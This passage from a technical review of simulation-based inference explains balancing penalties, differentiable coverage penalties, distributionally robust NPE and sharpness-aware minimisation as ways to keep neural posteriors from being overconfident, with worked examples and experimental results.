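$$\text{log loss} + \lambda\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\bigl[\hat d\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}\bigl[\hat d\bigr] - 1\Bigr)^2.$$

They recommend a strength of $\lambda = 100$. Each training step takes a batch with equal numbers of genuine and shuffled pairs, computes the classifier's outputs and averages them within each group. It then adds the two averages, subtracts 1, squares the result and multiplies it by 100 to get the penalty. The log loss already uses these outputs, so the penalty adds almost no computation.

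Suppose the classifier's average output is 0.85 on genuine pairs and 0.25 on shuffled ones. The sum is 1.10, so the penalty is 100 × 0.10² = 1.0. This is large compared with the average log loss of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every pair, which is only 0.69. Training can remove the penalty either by lowering the average on genuine pairs to 0.75, which makes the classifier more cautious, or by lowering the average on shuffled pairs to 0.15, which makes it more confident.

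Random variation between batches gives the penalty a second effect. Let $B$ be the sum of the two exact averages, and let $V_1$ and $V_0$ be the variances of the outputs across genuine and shuffled pairs. With $n$ independently drawn pairs in each batch, the average penalty is

$$\lambda(B-1)^2 + \frac{2\lambda}{n}\,(V_1 + V_0).$$

The last term penalises outputs that vary within either group, even if the classifier is perfectly balanced. For the classifier that is right 80% of the time, with $\lambda = 100$ and the study's batch size of 256, this term is 0.24 if the classifier always states 99% confidence and 0.09 if it always states 80%. The actual penalty can therefore discourage overconfidence that the balancing condition allows, at least when the classifier makes mistakes on its training pairs. This may account for some of the method's success, but the researchers did not test the two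 effects separately. The last term depends on the batch size and not on the simulation budget, so it shifts the optimum slightly even with unlimited simulations.

### Coverage and informativeness on six simulators

Delaunoy and colleagues compared balanced and ordinary NRE on six of the seven simulators from Hermans and colleagues' study, omitting the stellar stream. For each of eight budgets, from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, they trained five networks for 500 passes over the data and measured coverage on 10,000 new pairs.

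Ordinary NRE was often overconfident, especially at small simulation budgets. Balanced NRE was conservative on every simulator at every budget. As the budget grew, both methods moved towards exact coverage, balanced NRE always from above and ordinary NRE sometimes from below. These results are averages over five networks, so an individual network could still have been overconfident.

The balanced posteriors were less informative than those from ordinary NRE. They gave the true parameters a lower average log density, though still a higher one than the prior did. The difference between balanced and ordinary NRE shrank as the budget grew.

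The average squared distance between draws from a posterior and the true parameter is the sum of the posterior's variance and the squared distance between its mean and the truth. On the particle-collision problem, balancing increased the variance, as intended, but also moved the posterior means slightly further from the true values. Both effects made the posteriors less informative, and both faded with larger budgets.

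The researchers also varied the strength $\lambda$ from 1 to 32,768 on the particle-collision problem, using 1,024 simulations. The posteriors were overconfident and off-centre at low strengths. The average coverage error changed from negative to positive at about $\lambda = 25$, and the posterior collapsed to the prior at about $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and above.

Delaunoy and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the batch averages, and the formula above shows how that can happen. Suppose the best possible classifier is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence. Its log loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for one that always outputs 0.5. The noise term is zero for the constant classifier because its outputs do not vary. For the informative classifier, the noise term adds 0.09 when $\lambda = 100$, so its total of 0.59 is still lower than 0.69. When $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the term adds 0.90,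 which raises the total to 1.40 and makes the constant classifier the better of the two under this objective.

They recommend starting with a small $\lambda$ and raising it until the posterior becomes conservative. This requires enough held-out simulations to measure coverage, which a small budget may not provide. The default of 100 worked on all six simulators they tested, but they inferred at most three parameters at a time and note that the benefits are untested with many parameters.

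### Balancing a network that outputs the posterior

Most applied work uses neural posterior estimation (NPE) instead of NRE, as Delaunoy later pointed out. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, therefore extended the penalty to any method that gives a posterior density $q(\theta \mid x)$. They turn the density into a classifier by comparing it with the prior:

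$$\hat d(\theta,x) = \frac{q(\theta \mid x)}{q(\theta \mid x) + p(\theta)}.$$

Training then adds the same penalty as before, with $\lambda = 100$, to NPE's log loss. This form of the penalty requires computing the posterior density, so methods that can only draw samples from the posterior cannot use it.

The paper also gives the penalty a new interpretation. Let $\pi(y)$ be the actual shares of genuine and shuffled pairs, which are one half each, and let $\varpi(y)$ be the shares implied by the classifier's average output. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the penalty equals the chi-squared divergence between them:

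$$\chi^2 = \sum_{y} \frac{\bigl(\varpi(y) - \pi(y)\bigr)^2}{\pi(y)}.$$

In the example with averages of 0.85 and 0.25, the overall average is 0.55, so the classifier's outputs imply that 55% of pairs are genuine and 45% are shuffled. The divergence is 0.05²/0.5 + 0.05²/0.5 = 0.01, as before.

The log loss of NRE already penalises such an imbalance. Its excess over the minimum equals the KL divergence between $\pi(y)$ and $\varpi(y)$, plus a term for how well the classifier tells the pairs in each group apart from those in the other. Balancing gives extra weight to the first term, which concerns the overall shares. It therefore leaves the ideal solution unchanged, but it constrains the classifier little because it fixes only the average output.

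Delaunoy and colleagues tested balanced versions of NPE, NRE and contrastive NRE on four of the earlier simulators and an artificial problem called Two Moons. Contrastive NRE trains a network to identify which of several parameter values produced an observation. On the four earlier simulators, balancing generally made all three methods conservative, but it again lowered the log density when few simulations were available for training.

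On Two Moons, every method was overconfident, with or without balancing. Each observation in this problem is a point drawn from a crescent whose position depends on two parameters, partly through the absolute value of their sum. Two separate regions of parameter values can therefore produce the same point, so the posterior has two crescents. The overconfidence on this problem confirms that balancing does not guarantee conservative posteriors, even with only two parameters.

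With few simulations, balanced NPE also had trouble meeting the balance condition on the random-points and particle-collision problems. The researchers suspect this is because a normalising flow has to learn the shape of the prior as part of the posterior, while NRE multiplies its ratio by the exact prior. They therefore start training with a flow that approximately returns the prior, which is balanced. To do this, they initialise the flow's adjustable steps to leave their input almost unchanged, and add a fixed final step that turns the flow's bell curve into the prior. This reduced the imbalance, and with enough simulations the flow still learned an informative posterior.

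In his 2024 thesis, Delaunoy is more cautious about balancing. He writes that the theorems provide only intuition, because they hold on average and do not directly address coverage. He also concludes that a penalty-based method can fall short when very few simulations are available. When he separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty on the random-points problem, he found that balanced NPE had increased the aleatoric part but had not accounted for the epistemic part. A single network can only widen the posterior given by its one set of weights. He adds that most applied studies that reported overconfidence had not adopted balancing or any other conservative method.

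### Penalising coverage directly

Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, add a penalty based on coverage itself. For each training pair $(\theta^*, x^*)$, they compute how much of the posterior's probability lies at parameter values with a lower density than the true one:

$$r = \int q(\theta \mid x^*)\,\mathbf{1}\bigl\{q(\theta \mid x^*) < q(\theta^* \mid x^*)\bigr\}\,d\theta.$$

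This number is the rank of the true parameter. It is 1 if the true parameter is at the peak of the posterior and close to 0 if it is far out in a tail. A 95% region excludes the 5% of the probability where the density is lowest, so it contains the true parameter when the rank is at least 0.05. The posterior is therefore calibrated at every level exactly when the ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An overconfident posterior produces too many low ranks.

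The integral requires an estimate. NRE gives the density of its posterior but no direct way of drawing from it, so the method draws 16 parameter values $\theta_j$ from the prior and weights them:

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}\{q(\theta_j \mid x^*) < q(\theta^* \mid x^*)\}}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{q(\theta_j \mid x^*)}{p(\theta_j)}.$$

The weights correct for drawing from the prior instead of the posterior. The researchers use the same estimate for NPE.

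Gradient descent uses the derivative of the penalty with respect to the network's weights. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative can't guide training. The method therefore uses a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which keeps the exact 0 or 1 when computing the rank but computes the derivative as if the jump were a short ramp. This derivative is nonzero whenever the density of a drawn value is close to that of the true parameter.

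Finally, the method sorts the ranks of the $N$ pairs in a batch from lowest to highest, using a version of sorting that also has useful derivatives. If the ranks are uniform, the $i$-th lowest should be about $i/N$. The penalty is the average squared difference:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{i}{N} - \hat r_{(i)}\right)^2.$$

This is the calibrated variant, which penalises ranks that are too low and ranks that are too high. The conservative variant replaces each difference by zero when the rank is higher than its target, so it only penalises ranks that are too low. The full loss for NPE is

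$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(\theta_i \mid x_i) + \lambda R,$$

with $\lambda = 5$ in the main experiments. For NRE, the classifier's log loss replaces the first term.

The table works through a batch of five pairs.

| Sorted rank | Target | Target minus rank | Squared, calibrated variant | Squared, conservative variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.0324 | 0.0324 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
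| 0.70 | 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.023 | 0.019 |

The lowest rank, 0.02, belongs to a true parameter outside the 95% region. After multiplication by 5, the penalties are 0.12 and 0.10. Most of each penalty comes from the two lowest ranks. Training can raise these ranks by widening the posterior for those observations or by moving it closer to the true parameters.

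### Why the log loss has to stay

The prior has perfect coverage, so a coverage penalty alone cannot make a network learn anything. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) shows that many other distributions also have perfect coverage. For a normal posterior whose mean is a linear function of the data, almost any linear function gives correct coverage if the variance is increased enough to account for the resulting error.

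In the earlier example, the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a model moves its mean only half as far from the prior mean as it should. The exact posterior mean has a variance of 99 and the model misses half of each movement, so its error has a variance of 1 + 99/4 = 25.75. If the model reports the corresponding standard deviation of 5.1, its regions have perfect coverage at every level, even though they are five times as wide as necessary. Its expected log loss is 3.04, compared with 1.42 for the exact posterior and 3.72 for the prior.

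Training on coverage alone can stop at any of these solutions, so the combined loss relies on the log loss to select the informative ones. The 2026 paper proposes a different coverage loss whose only minimum is the exact posterior. This loss measures coverage relative to reference points that depend on the observation. It needs only samples from the model, so it also works for models that cannot compute a density.

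### Experiments with the coverage penalty

Falkiewicz and colleagues tested their method on the same six simulators and eight budgets as the original study of balancing, again with five networks each and 10,000 test pairs. To avoid favouring their own method, they did not measure coverage with the estimate used in training.

With the conservative variant, NRE was conservative in every case except the random-points problem with 1,024 simulations. It typically gave the true parameters a higher density than balanced NRE did, close to that of ordinary NRE, and its results varied less between runs. On these problems, the coverage penalty therefore protected against overconfidence nearly as well as balancing, with a smaller loss of informativeness.

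The conservative variant of NPE was conservative on five of the six simulators but failed at every budget on the sixth, merging black holes. The researchers expect that a larger $\lambda$ would fix this failure and the one on the random-points problem, but they do not report testing this. On the queue problem, extreme values in the data made training difficult at the four largest budgets, and the density at the true parameters fell as the budget grew.

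In some cases, NPE gave the true parameters a higher density with the penalty than without it. Falkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits overfitting as well as overconfidence. If so, it can improve both coverage and log loss when an ordinary network would overfit badly.

The calibrated variant did worse than the conservative one. It improved coverage on only some of the simulators, and its posteriors were less informative. Its credible regions contained the truth too rarely at low levels and too often at high levels. These errors roughly cancelled in the average, so the problem was visible only in the full coverage curve.

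Noise in the estimated ranks may explain this pattern. Suppose a posterior has nearly all its probability in 1% of the range of a uniform prior. All 16 draws from the prior then miss that region 85% of the time, and when they do, the estimated rank is 1 unless the true parameter is far out in a tail. Such errors push the estimates towards the extremes, so if training makes the estimates uniform, the exact ranks must be bunched in the middle. Too few true parameters are then near the peak, which lowers coverage at low levels, and too few are in the tails, which raises coverage at high levels.

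In a separate test of the conservative variant, with 1,024 simulations of particle collisions, using more draws per rank brought coverage closer to the stated level and made the posterior more informative. But each draw requires another evaluation of the network. On an ordinary processor, training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. On a graphics processor, which evaluates many draws at once, training took about twice as long as without the penalty, as long as the draws fitted in memory. Delaunoy, who also co-wrote the coverage study, in principle prefers penalising coverage to balancing, but notes that it requires this extra computation.

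### Why ranks on training pairs can look too good

Both penalties are computed on the same simulations as the log loss, so they can underestimate the overconfidence they are meant to correct. Falkiewicz and colleagues do not discuss this. The log loss raises the density at each training parameter, which also moves that parameter's rank towards 1. If a network memorises its training pairs, every true parameter is at the peak of its posterior, so every rank is 1 and the conservative penalty is zero, even though the network may have very poor coverage on new pairs.

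This can happen without memorisation. In the earlier regression with 20 examples and 10 coefficients, the model estimated about half the true noise variance, which matched its errors on the training data. The ranks of the 20 training outcomes would therefore look roughly uniform, and neither variant would penalise the model much, even though its 95% interval covered only 66% of new outcomes.

The calibrated variant can make overconfidence worse. Suppose the regression model predicted the larger variance that matches its errors on new data. The training outcomes would then be too close to the centres of its predictions, their ranks would be too high, and the penalty would favour narrower intervals. The conservative variant does not penalise ranks that are too high, so it is the safer choice when data are scarce.

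The conservative penalty improved coverage on new pairs, even with small budgets, so ranks on training pairs must carry some useful information. Chance may also contribute to the improvement, because some ranks in any batch fall below their targets even if the posterior is perfectly calibrated. Wider posteriors reduce these shortfalls, and the penalty does not penalise ranks that become too high. It therefore favours posteriors somewhat wider than the training pairs alone would justify.

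Computing the ranks on held-out pairs would remove the bias, but it would leave fewer simulations for the log loss. Laplante and colleagues avoid this trade-off by training the network on the worst case among datasets close to the original training set.

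## Training against the worst nearby dataset

If scientists ran a simulator again for the same number of simulations, they would get a slightly different training set, and a network that had overfitted the first set would usually do worse on the second. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) accounts for this by minimising the highest average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training examples, rather than the average loss on the examples themselves. Laplante and colleagues apply DRO to neural posterior estimation (NPE) and call the result DRO-NPE.

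Suppose each of a network's posteriors has a narrow peak close to its training parameter. The training loss is low, but it would rise sharply if the parameters moved slightly away from the peaks. Wider posteriors have a higher training loss, but it rises much less when the parameters move. Training against the worst nearby dataset therefore favours wider posteriors.

### The distance between two datasets

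DRO-NPE measures distance with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For two datasets of equal size, one pairs each example in the first with a different example in the second, so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible. The square root of that average is the Wasserstein distance of order 2. The datasets {0, 1} and {0.1, 1.3}, for example, have pairs that are 0.1 and 0.3 apart, so their distance is $\sqrt{(0.01+0.09)/2} \approx 0.22$. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the definition is

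$$W_2(P,Q) = \Bigl(\inf_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\bigl[\|z-z'\|^2\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing draws from $P$ with draws from $Q$.

In DRO-NPE, each example $z = (x, \theta)$ combines an observation with its parameters, so both can move. Let $\hat P_n$ be the distribution that gives equal probability to each of the $n$ training pairs, and let $\ell_\phi(z) = -\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ be the loss on one pair. The worst-case loss is

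$$L_\varepsilon(\phi) = \sup_{\tilde P:\,W_2(\tilde P, \hat P_n)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\tilde P}\bigl[\ell_\phi(z)\bigr].$$

The distributions $\tilde P$ form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the training sample. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the ball contains only that sample, so the method reduces to ordinary training.

Other versions of DRO only reweight the training examples. Laplante and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein ball because it also contains distributions over pairs that the simulator never produced in training. The difference matters most for a network that fits all its training pairs closely, since no reweighting of those pairs would give it a high loss.

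### How the worst case limits miscoverage

The theoretical argument for DRO-NPE starts from the distance between the training sample and the true distribution $P$ of simulated pairs. This distance tends to shrink as the sample grows. For any small probability $\delta$, there is a radius $\varepsilon(n,\delta)$ such that $P$ lies inside the ball with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that extreme values are rare enough. When $P$ is inside the ball, the worst case is at least as bad as $P$, so

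$$L(\phi) \le L_\varepsilon(\phi) \quad \text{for every } \phi.$$

The inequality holds for all weights at once, so it holds for the weights that training selects. The ordinary training loss has no such guarantee and is usually too low for those weights.

The true loss $L(\phi)$ in turn limits errors in coverage. It equals the expected KL divergence from the exact posterior plus a constant $H$, the exact posterior's average entropy. Laplante and colleagues define two measures of error that cannot exceed this KL divergence.

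The first, KL-based miscoverage, compares the model's credible region with the exact posterior separately for each observation. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the exact posterior gives to the model's region of level $\gamma$. Then

$$\text{KL}_{\text{cov}}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[c(x)\log\frac{c(x)}{\gamma} + \bigl(1-c(x)\bigr)\log\frac{1-c(x)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Ordinary expected coverage is the average of $c(x)$, so shortfalls and excesses can cancel. In KL-based miscoverage, every deviation adds to the total. The earlier model's 95% regions contain the truth 90% of the time for half of all observations and always for the other half. Its KL-based miscoverage is 0.036.

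For the same reason, a network that always returns the prior no longer gets a perfect score. In the earlier example, with a prior of standard deviation 10 and an exact posterior of standard deviation 1, the prior's 50% region extends 6.7 on either side of the centre. The exact posterior lies almost entirely inside this region for some observations and almost entirely outside it for others. The average of $c(x)$ is 50%, but the KL-based miscoverage is about 0.58, close to the maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at this level.

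KL-based miscalibration covers all levels together. It uses the same ranks of true parameters as Falkiewicz and colleagues' coverage penalty. For each observation, it measures the KL divergence between the distribution of ranks and the uniform distribution, then averages the result over observations. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which requires the ranks to be uniform only over all observations taken together. The full definition also allows ranks by quantities other than density, such as distance from a fixed reference point.

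For ranks by density, and under mild conditions, the whole argument is

$$\text{KL}_{\text{cov}}(\gamma) \;\le\; \text{KL}_{\text{cal}} \;\le\; L(\phi) - H \;\le\; L_\varepsilon(\phi) - H.$$

Lowering the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper limit on both errors. Since $H$ is unknown, nobody can calculate how large the remaining errors might be. The limit also applies to errors in both directions, so lowering it does not by itself make the posterior conservative.

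### From the worst case to a gradient penalty

Computing the worst case exactly would mean searching for the most harmful movement of every training pair at every training step. For a small radius there is a shortcut. If pair $z_i$ moves by $u_i$, its loss changes by about $\nabla_z \ell_\phi(z_i)\cdot u_i$, where the gradient is taken with respect to the data and parameters in the pair, not the network's weights. The movements have to satisfy

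$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|u_i\|^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

The most harmful choice moves every pair in the direction of its gradient, and moves pairs with larger gradients further. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average loss then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square of the gradients. DRO-NPE therefore minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_\phi(z_i) + \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl\|\nabla_z \ell_\phi(z_i)\bigr\|^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

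Laplante and colleagues prove that adding a remainder $C\varepsilon^2$ to this objective makes it an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Their proof starts from an equivalent form of the worst case, in which pairs can move any distance but pay a price $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance:

$$L_\varepsilon(\phi) = \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z'}\bigl(\ell_\phi(z') - \lambda\|z'-z_i\|^2\bigr)\right\}.$$

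If the loss is smooth and grows at most quadratically, then for some constant $C$ it satisfies

$$\ell_\phi(z') \le \ell_\phi(z_i) + \nabla_z\ell_\phi(z_i)\cdot(z'-z_i) + C\|z'-z_i\|^2.$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = C + t$, moving pair $i$ can increase the loss, net of the penalty, by at most $\|\nabla_z\ell_\phi(z_i)\|^2/4t$. Let $G$ be the root-mean-square gradient norm. The worst-case loss is then at most the training loss plus $C\varepsilon^2 + t\varepsilon^2 + G^2/4t$. The last two terms are smallest when $t = G/2\varepsilon$, where they sum to $\varepsilon G$.

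The researchers show that two common kinds of normalising flow meet these conditions. In their experiments, they replaced the flow's default activation function with tanh, whose outputs are bounded, so that the proof would apply. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) gives a corresponding lower bound for smooth losses, with a remainder that also shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. For a small radius and a fixed network, the penalty therefore closely approximates the effect of the worst case. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that similar gradient penalties already help train networks against deliberately misleading inputs.

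### A worked example

Suppose a model always centres its posterior on the observation $x$ and learns only the width $s$ of a bell curve. If $r_i = \theta_i - x_i$ is its error on training pair $i$, the loss is

$$\ell(z_i) = \log s + \frac{r_i^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The derivative with respect to $\theta_i$ is $r_i/s^2$ and the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $-r_i/s^2$, so the squared length of the gradient is $2r_i^2/s^4$. If the training errors have a root mean square of $m$, the objective is

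$$\log s + \frac{m^2}{2s^2} + \frac{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon m}{s^2} + \text{constant},$$

and its minimum is at

$$s^2 = m^2 + 2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon m.$$

Ordinary training would give $s = m$. In this example, $m = 0.5$ and the errors on new pairs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.65. The table shows the effect of increasing the radius.

| ε | Width s | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | 95% interval covers |
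|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 94% |
| 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

A radius of about 0.12 gives the correct width. A larger radius narrows the gap between training and test loss further, but the test loss rises because the intervals become too wide. A fixed radius would also leave the intervals too wide even with unlimited data, so the radius $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as the number of simulations grows. If it does, the objective approaches the ordinary loss for any fixed network. Laplante and colleagues have not proved that the trained network converges to the exact posterior when the data also determine $\varepsilon$.

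### What the dropped remainder leaves out

For this model, the worst case can be solved exactly. In the most harmful dataset, each $\theta_i$ and $x_i$ are moved apart, which raises the root-mean-square error from $m$ to $m + \sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. The exact worst-case loss therefore exceeds DRO-NPE's objective by $\varepsilon^2/s^2$, and it is smallest at width $s = m + \sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. This table compares the two objectives at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

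| Training error m | Width, ordinary training | Width, gradient penalty | Width, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The approximation is good when training errors are large compared with $\varepsilon$, but it fails when the model fits its training data perfectly. In that case the gradient penalty disappears, while the exact worst case still gives a positive width. Laplante and colleagues expect the remainder to be negligible in most cases, and they prove that it vanishes for a fixed network if $\varepsilon$ shrinks fast enough. But in this example, training can make the remainder arbitrarily large by shrinking $s$.

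They also argue that a large $\varepsilon$ favours densities that change slowly around the training pairs, because the penalty is zero only if every gradient is zero. But the gradient is also zero at the top of a narrow peak, so a network that puts every training parameter exactly at such a peak would avoid both this penalty and the coverage penalty of Falkiewicz and colleagues.

That state may be hard to reach in practice. In this example, the gradient has a length of about 141 at one standard deviation from the centre of a peak of width 0.01, so the penalty at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about 14. Small remaining errors therefore add a large penalty when the posterior is narrow. The penalty also discourages posteriors that shift abruptly when the observation changes slightly, which a network that memorises separate examples is likely to produce.

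### The effect of the radius on Lotka–Volterra

Laplante and colleagues trained DRO-NPE with a range of radii on 2,048 predator-prey simulations, repeating each run with five random seeds. The results followed the same pattern as the worked example. With a very small radius, the training loss was far below the test loss. The test loss was lowest at $\varepsilon = 0.14$. At larger radii, the gap between the two losses kept narrowing, but the test loss rose.

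Similar patterns appeared with other simulation budgets and on an artificial problem with five parameters. A larger radius generally raised coverage, and the radius that brought coverage closest to the stated level shrank as the number of simulations grew. This supports the idea that the penalty compensates for scarce data.

The networks trained for 1,000 passes over the data without early stopping, which makes overfitting more severe than in much applied work. In a separate test on Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, early stopping made ordinary NPE more conservative and greatly improved its log loss. Early stopping may therefore provide some of the benefit that a larger radius gave in the main experiments. DRO-NPE was comparatively well calibrated with or without early stopping.

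### Choosing the radius

To choose the radius $\varepsilon$, the researchers hold back 10% of the simulations and train on the rest with ten values between 0.001 and 10. An optimisation algorithm picks each new value based on the earlier results. They select the value with the lowest estimated KL-based miscalibration on the held-out simulations, then retrain on all the simulations.

On Lotka–Volterra with 2,048 simulations, this criterion brought coverage closest to the stated level. Choosing by log loss or by the ordinary coverage error at the 95% level gave somewhat more conservative posteriors. The 95% coverage error fell almost steadily as the radius grew, so it tended to favor larger radii. Ranks based on distance from a reference point led to overconfidence.

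The researchers estimate KL-based miscalibration with a small classifier. For each held-out pair, they compute the rank of the true parameter and the total variance of the posterior. They then train a logistic regression to distinguish these ranks from random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, the estimated miscalibration is zero.

With a budget of 1,024, only 103 pairs are available for this, so the classifier has just three coefficients to avoid overfitting. The paper acknowledges that it can miss some kinds of miscalibration. The prior, for example, has uniform ranks and the same variance for every observation, so apart from noise it would again get a perfect score, although the exact measure would detect the problem. This matters less for choosing $\varepsilon$, because a posterior that is too wide usually has too many high ranks, which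 the classifier can detect. On Lotka–Volterra, the estimate was lowest at an intermediate radius, as it should be.

The criterion penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence, so it favours calibrated posteriors over conservative ones. Users who want more conservative posteriors can subtract a term to favour larger radii. In a test with 1,024 Lotka–Volterra simulations, subtracting this term made the posteriors more conservative and slightly lowered the log loss, which suggests that the original criterion had selected too small a radius.

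The selected radius fell as the simulation budget grew on most problems, but it differed widely between problems. Some variation is expected because the Wasserstein distance depends on the units and scale of the data and parameters. A radius that works for one simulator is therefore a poor guide to the right radius for another.

Most of the computation goes into this search. With a fixed radius, DRO-NPE takes about twice as long as ordinary NPE on a CPU and about 1.25 times as long on a GPU. These are the GPU times for Lotka–Volterra.

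| Simulations | Ordinary NPE | DRO-NPE, fixed radius | DRO-NPE, including the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 73 seconds | 93 seconds | 1,521 seconds |
| 4,096 | 233 seconds | 286 seconds | 4,249 seconds |
| 16,384 | 826 seconds | 976 seconds | 13,138 seconds |

The full procedure takes 16 to 21 times as long as ordinary NPE, but only 25 minutes with 1,024 simulations. The extra time hardly matters when the simulator is as slow as the one behind the Quijote collection.

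### The guarantee requires too large a radius

The theory requires a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. Laplante and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the radius on Two Moons, the problem with crescent-shaped posteriors, using 1,024 simulations.

| Method | Radius | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that guarantees the bound with 95% probability | 8.90 | Almost none |
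| Bootstrap estimate of the distance to the true distribution | 0.129 | 34 seconds |
| Search with held-out simulations | About 0.001 | Over 1,000 seconds |

The formula's radius is too large to be useful. Two Moons has two parameters and two data values, and at least 95% of the probability lies in a four-dimensional box with sides of 2.24. No two points in that box are more than 4.48 apart, so a ball with the formula's radius of 8.90 contains every distribution on the box. Even with 16,384 simulations, the radius is 5.11, which is still larger than 4.48. The bound is valid, but it would hold whatever the simulations had produced.

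The bootstrap estimate, obtained by resampling the training set many times and measuring how far the resampled sets lie from the original, is about 100 times the radius selected by the search. In this experiment, the true distribution was therefore probably outside the ball that DRO-NPE used, so the worst-case loss could have been lower than the true loss. The researchers acknowledge this gap between theory and practice but have not yet studied how well networks trained with the bootstrap radius are calibrated. So far, the evidence for DRO-NPE comes from experiments with a tuned gradient penalty, not from the theorem.

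More simulations would close the gap only slowly. If the data and parameters together have $d$ dimensions and $d$ is greater than 4, the guaranteed radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of simulations. Lotka–Volterra has 20 data values and four parameters, so $d = 24$. Going from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations would reduce the radius by only 11%, and halving it would take about 17 million times as many simulations. Reducing the data to a few summary values first, as many applications do, would help by lowering $d$.

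*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) avoids this dependence on dimension by making stronger assumptions, including a limit on how quickly the loss's gradient can change. The required radius then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but it also grows with the complexity of the network, so the result helps little when a network has far more weights than training examples.

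Laplante and colleagues use these results to compare DRO-NPE with ordinary NPE. They bound how much each method's expected loss can exceed that of the best possible network. Apart from smaller terms that are the same for both, the bounds are

$$2\varepsilon_n G(\phi^*) \quad \text{for DRO-NPE}, \qquad \varepsilon_n\bigl[G(\phi^*) + G(\hat\phi)\bigr] \quad \text{for ordinary NPE}.$$

Here $G(\phi^*)$ and $G(\hat\phi)$ are the root-mean-square gradients of the best network and of the one that ordinary training selects, and $\varepsilon_n$ is the radius that the stronger assumptions allow. The upper bound for DRO-NPE is smaller when ordinary training produces unusually steep densities, which overfitting tends to cause. However, a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller loss, and the gradient assumption may fail for normalising flows unless their parameters are bounded.

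### Other worst cases

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), one of the training algorithms in Morosini and colleagues' experiments, trains against the worst nearby weights instead of the worst nearby data:

$$\min_\phi \max_{\|e\|\le\rho} \hat L_n(\phi + e).$$

At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. Each step therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one.

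Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain why this can reduce a classifier's confidence. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct category under the current weights and $\tilde p$ the lower probability under the shifted weights. They prove that the loss at the shifted weights is at least

$$-\log p - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p} > 1,$$

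where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. The term with $\lambda$ resembles a reward for uncertain predictions. If the shift lowers the probability from 99% to 98%, for example, $\lambda$ is 2. This explains the direction of the effect but does not guarantee calibration.

In experiments, SAM reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 2.4% to 0.9%. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it reduced the ECE from 9.7% to 1.8% and raised accuracy from 71% to 75%. After temperature scaling, the transformer trained with SAM still had a lower ECE than the one trained without it (1.7% compared with 3.7%), whereas label smoothing usually gives no such advantage after temperature scaling. These experiments used the full training sets, so they do not show whether SAM also works when data are scarce. It should suit that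 case, because few examples leave many nearby weights plausible, but the radius $\rho$ does not adjust automatically to the amount of data.

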